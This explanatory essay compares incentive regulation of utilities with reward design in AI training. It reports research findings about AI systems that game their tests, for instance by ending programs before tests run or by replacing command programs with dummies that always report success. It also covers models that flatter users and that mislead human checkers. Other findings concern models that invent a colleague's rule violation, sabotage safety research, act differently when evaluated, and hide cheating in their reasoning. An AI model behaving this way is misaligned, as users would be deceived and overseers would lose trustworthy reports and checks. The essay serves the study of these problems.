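AI developers face a similar choice between fixed tests and judgement. A fixed test always gives the same answer the same score, while a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, reads the whole answer and decides how good it is. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model choose between pairs of answers according to written principles, for example by picking the less harmful one, and used those choices to train another model. The principles work like constrained discretion because they set out what matters but, unlike a rubric, don't list what each answer must contain.

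A judge can also do something like a prudence review. If an AI agent deletes a file that turns out to be important, a test of the outcome would penalise it. A judge with the full record could see whether the agent had checked for a backup and had good reason to think the file was unused.

Open-ended judgement can also catch what a checklist misses, as it did in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. But those judges were only checking the result. If their overall verdict had been the reward, training would have begun to reinforce whatever swayed it.

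Some AI judges are easy to fool. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues studied judges that were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it. Several often accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". The researchers had noticed this flaw when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings like these, because its judge rewarded them. Training a judge on such empty responses almost eliminated these particular errors.

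Human evaluators make subtler mistakes. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained models on rewards designed to reflect human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. The training didn't make the models more accurate, but people became 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers to questions about long texts, and 18 points more likely on programming problems. The models had learned to defend wrong answers more persuasively and to write faulty programs that were harder to check.

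Winning over a judge in this way is the counterpart of regulatory capture, and flattery is its most familiar form. It can happen without friendship or the hope of a job, because training tries a huge number of answers on the same judge and reinforces the ones the judge rates highly. If the judge rates agreement highly, the model learns to agree. Another problem resembles the revolving door between regulators and the companies they oversee. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges tend to favour models trained on text written by the judge itself or by a closely related model. Choosing a judge from another developer is a bit like banning regulators from joining those companies.

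Developers can limit the harm from a fooled judge by combining judges with tests. Suppose a program earns 1 point for passing its tests, and a judge can only deduct points, for instance when the program recognises the tests and prints the expected results. Flattering the judge then can't raise the score of a program that fails. A program that cheats on the tests can still escape the deduction if it fools the judge, but it scores no higher than it would with tests alone. This doesn't work for a poem or a difficult conversation, because no test can set the starting score.

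OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it in April 2025 because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were good. It has since said that it will give such testers' impressions more weight and will block a release over behavioural problems even when the metrics are good.

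## Where a trained model differs from a regulated firm

A regulated company already seeks profit, and a payment formula changes only which actions are profitable. Training may change a model's goals as well as its behavior. Some lessons from regulation depend on this difference much more than others.

### What a reward does to a model

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that researchers often assume too quickly that a trained AI will be a "reward optimizer", an agent that would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, training has never strengthened a plan to press it, and pressing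 it could change the robot so that it no longer clears up rubbish.

Turner argues that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that aim to do so. This is a reply to the common counterargument that training must produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recall in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that one game-playing system earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

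Turner's essay covers policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner wrote that he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. That gap matters more now, because language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Their reasoning during a task may already take the grader into account, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that tendency.

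Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python language, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

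grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

If the shares were 70 and 30 percent, the gap would be 40 points. As a check, they measured the gap in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. It was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. They then examined o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several stages of a training run before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed close to zero. Late in the run, the model's willingness to break a promise to its supervisor also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

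These results are evidence against the idea that language models ignore reward, but they don't refute Turner. A model might please its grader as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, and the test doesn't distinguish between these motives.

Lessons about omitted quality apply to a trained model whatever its motives, because training strengthens high-scoring behaviour. Other lessons, such as those about the ratchet effect and fines, assume an agent that looks ahead. They might apply to a model that reasons about its grader, but not to one with only learned habits.

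Withdrawing a reward also affects a firm and a model differently. Once Edison's survey bonus ended, planners had nothing to gain from scrambling telephone numbers. But a model that has learned to exploit weak tests may keep doing so after release, when nobody is scoring it.

### When reward hacking spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the experiment:

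1. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents.
2. They used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, with tests that the model could fool, for instance by ending the program before any test ran.
3. They tested the model in situations that had nothing to do with passing those tests.

Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

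In "inoculation prompting", the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but this leads to less misconduct of other kinds. One plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to see itself as bad, and that permission to cheat avoids this. Rogero notes that researchers understand the effect poorly and have found gaps in the protection.

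Later studies differ on how far learning to cheat leads to other misconduct. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied four openly available models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but only some then misbehaved more widely. Much of the increase in misconduct came from a test in which the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a rule violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. One model did this in 65 percent of trials, but its overall misconduct score was only 12.8 percent. Giving the models permission to cheat had no clear benefit.

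Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat. Runs that learned to cheat ended with more misconduct than runs that didn't. But when the instructions said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", misconduct scores stayed about as low as in runs that never learned to cheat.

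They also tried giving this permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model came to speak favourably of cheating and defended that view in debate. But once it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

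In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on more varied tasks, let the models discover the cheats themselves, and found almost no wider misconduct. Even telling a model never to cheat while still rewarding it for cheating did not make it misbehave elsewhere. Both models could still become broadly misaligned, and did when the researchers trained them on examples of bad behaviour. Their best guess is that varied tasks taught the models a set of tricks instead of a general disposition. They also suspect that invented documents make a model more likely to treat cheating as part of a bad character, but Jose and Stastny saw cheating spread without any documents.

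The evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks is firmer. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in one test setting later cheated on harder programming problems, in up to 14 percent of the answers that passed the visible tests.

Edison is a poor parallel for the spread of cheating into other kinds of misconduct. The company's staff cheated on both the customer survey and the injury count, but their bonuses depended on both figures. Each kind of cheating had its own reward, so a dishonest habit need not have spread from one department to another. In the AI experiments, training never rewarded the model for framing a colleague. A closer parallel would be a planner who learned to scramble telephone numbers and then, with no bonus at stake, began sabotaging the company's safety equipment.

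A loophole in one part of a utility's formula mostly costs customers the money attached to that part, but a loophole in an unimportant training task might make a model less trustworthy at everything else. That risk strengthens the case for accurate measures and careful checking, and it means a loophole can be worth fixing even if nobody cares about the task.

### No return to protect

A payment formula has to let a reasonably efficient company cover its costs and attract investors, but a model has no investors and can't go bankrupt. In the equation R = a + (1 − b)C, the fixed sum a can determine whether a utility survives. Adding a constant to every reward in GRPO has no effect, because the method only compares answers with one another.

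Unmeasured quality and excess profit are both reasons to weaken a regulated company's incentives, but only unmeasured quality is a reason to weaken a model's. Bankruptcy also limits a regulator's penalties, since a fine larger than what a company has left adds no deterrence, while a developer can penalize a model without that limit.

Companies' need for money helps regulation in one way, by giving them a reason to challenge mistakes that hurt them. Ofgem's outperformance wedge, for example, ended after the companies appealed. A model in training has no such process, so the developer has to look for its own mistakes. When a faulty reward favours the model, training strengthens whatever behaviour exploits the fault.

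### Rerunning history

A developer can train copies of one model with and without a particular reward to test its effect. Nobody can rerun Edison from 1997 without the survey bonus. Much of the evidence on utilities therefore compares different companies, or the same company before and after a change, which leaves room for other explanations.

A regulator almost never gets evidence about the effect of a single change as clear as Jose and Stastny's. They compared four runs of the model that had read the documents with five of the model that had not. All four runs in the first group scored higher for misconduct than any of the other five. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only one puts the four highest scores together, so if the documents made no difference, the chance of that result would be 1 in 126, or 0.8 percent.

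Developers can also plant faults in a model and practise finding them, whereas utility auditors have no company with a deliberately planted fraud to practise on. Anthropic once trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model so that others could test their methods.

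These advantages strengthen the lessons about auditing and revising a formula, but inspection still misses problems. Anthropic acknowledged in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Jose and Stastny's documents show how interviews can also mislead. The model gave the answers the researchers had hoped for, but later training still made it worse.

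A model may also behave differently when it knows it is being inspected. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their cheating models that it was being evaluated, its misconduct fell more than when they told it to act ethically. This evidence is tentative because they had few samples and tested only two models. But retraining against misconduct is risky if it mainly teaches the model to recognize when someone is checking. Højmark and colleagues warn that retraining might change what the model believes the grader rewards without changing its underlying preferences.

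### More attempts and more ability

Training tries far more strategies than a company's staff can. Suppose only one attempt in 10,000 would find a particular loophole. If each of Edison's 296 planners in 2004 had tried one idea, the chance that anyone found it would have been about 3 percent. A training run with 80,000 attempts would almost certainly find it, and the reward would then lead the model to use it more often.

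Yudelson and Ivanov designed some tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did, by replacing the programs that run commands with dummies that always reported success.

It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more often. *SpecBench* (2026) scored programming agents on both visible and hidden tests. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests. All of them did worse on the hidden tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images, also found that larger models hacked less. Its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9 percent under the better of two rewards.

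But other evidence suggests that more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, that found this pattern except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a paper that tested models on programming problems with contradictory tests, found the same pattern except among Anthropic's Claude models. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

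Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared five leading models. Most cheated more as tasks got harder, and instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. A stronger model gets stuck less often, so it can cheat less overall even if it is more likely to cheat when it does get stuck. The table uses invented figures to show how this could happen.

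| | Solves honestly | Cheats when stuck | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | half the time | 20% |
| Stronger model, same tasks | 90% | every time | 10% |
| Stronger model, harder tasks | 50% | every time | 50% |

Developers give stronger models harder tasks, so a falling rate of reward hacking on a fixed set of tasks is only mildly reassuring. Rogero says the methods are also becoming more sophisticated, from a boat circling for points to coordinated attacks on other companies' computers.

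These differences make the lessons about proxies and omitted quality more urgent for AI than for utilities. Price caps had fairly mild effects on telephone service, but the managers responding to them had limited time and cared about other things, so those effects are a poor guide to what an optimised model would do.

### Fines and whistleblowers

A fine deters a company that expects it, whereas a penalty in training makes the punished behaviour less likely afterwards, even if the model did not know the rule. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with two ways of penalising detected cheating, using a 4-billion-parameter model that could cheat by overwriting its tests or flattering a medical patient. The best methods matched the performance of models trained where cheating was impossible.

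Training can penalise only behaviour that a detector finds. A fine can also change a firm's undetected conduct, because managers may start checking their other figures, although Southern Water's 2008 fine evidently didn't have this effect. Calculations of how large a penalty must be therefore apply better to AI training than the idea of making an example of one offender does.

Trained models have an even weaker counterpart to whistleblowers. Edison's planners had their own consciences and careers, and one person's objection could expose what others were hiding. Copies of a model share whatever habits training gave them. A developer can have a different model review the copies' work, but that model, like an outside auditor, lacks a colleague's knowledge of the scheme.

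A model's written reasoning sometimes provides inside information instead. Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before cheating, while Kimi K2.5 never announced it. Golechha and colleagues compared runs with and without a KL penalty, which limits how far training moves a model. With the penalty, the model more often reasoned as though it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. They tried this in only a few runs, but the result suggests that a method for limiting reward hacking could also make it harder to see.

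### Agents more capable than their overseers

Economists treat regulation as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a regulator, relies on an agent whose costs or actions it can't fully observe. In most of their models, the agent gains only modestly at the principal's expense. The economist Robin Hanson has cited this as evidence against some of the most serious predictions about AI.

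That reassurance depends on an assumption in almost all of the models, which is that the principal knows every action the agent could take and is unsure only which one it took. An AI much more capable than its developer might find a harmful action that the developer never imagined. Economists can easily write a model in which this happens, but the bad result then follows directly from the assumption, and the model doesn't help us judge how likely it is.

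The models also rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, since economists have seldom needed them. Most assume that somebody can enforce the contract, as the California Public Utilities Commission could when it ordered Edison to pay refunds. They also count only what the principal loses on the job, which leaves out any harm the agent might later do to the principal with the money or influence it had gained.

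Rauba and colleagues want researchers to treat groups of AI agents as principal-agent problems. One objection is that people often fail to maximise their own gain as economic theory assumes. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption suits AI agents better because developers train them to optimise an objective, but they overlook Turner's distinction between optimising a model for a score and giving it the aim of scoring well. They are more convincing in answering the objection that better technology will let a supervisor see everything, arguing that checking every step would take so much work that there would be little point in delegating.

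Two kinds of AI deception match problems described in established theory. A model that secretly acts against its instructions resembles a company that skips maintenance. One that hides its true aims until after release resembles a company that exaggerates its costs before a price review. This comparison helps a developer choose between closer monitoring and better tests before release, but it doesn't reveal actions that the developer hasn't thought of.

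*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) applies the theory to personal assistants that keep working for months. Su argues that an incentive must be something the principal can set and the agent can observe, must depend on verified results, and must affect what the agent can do or gain. In an experiment with two models and 60 tasks, motivational wording in the instructions had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more resources, such as a stronger model or more time to think, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent.

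That result is weak evidence that AI agents respond to incentives, because extra resources would help an agent whether or not it was trying to earn them. Using them also cost 4.8 times as much. At that cost, even a 100 percent success rate gives more successes for the money only where the agent would otherwise succeed less than about 21 percent of the time.
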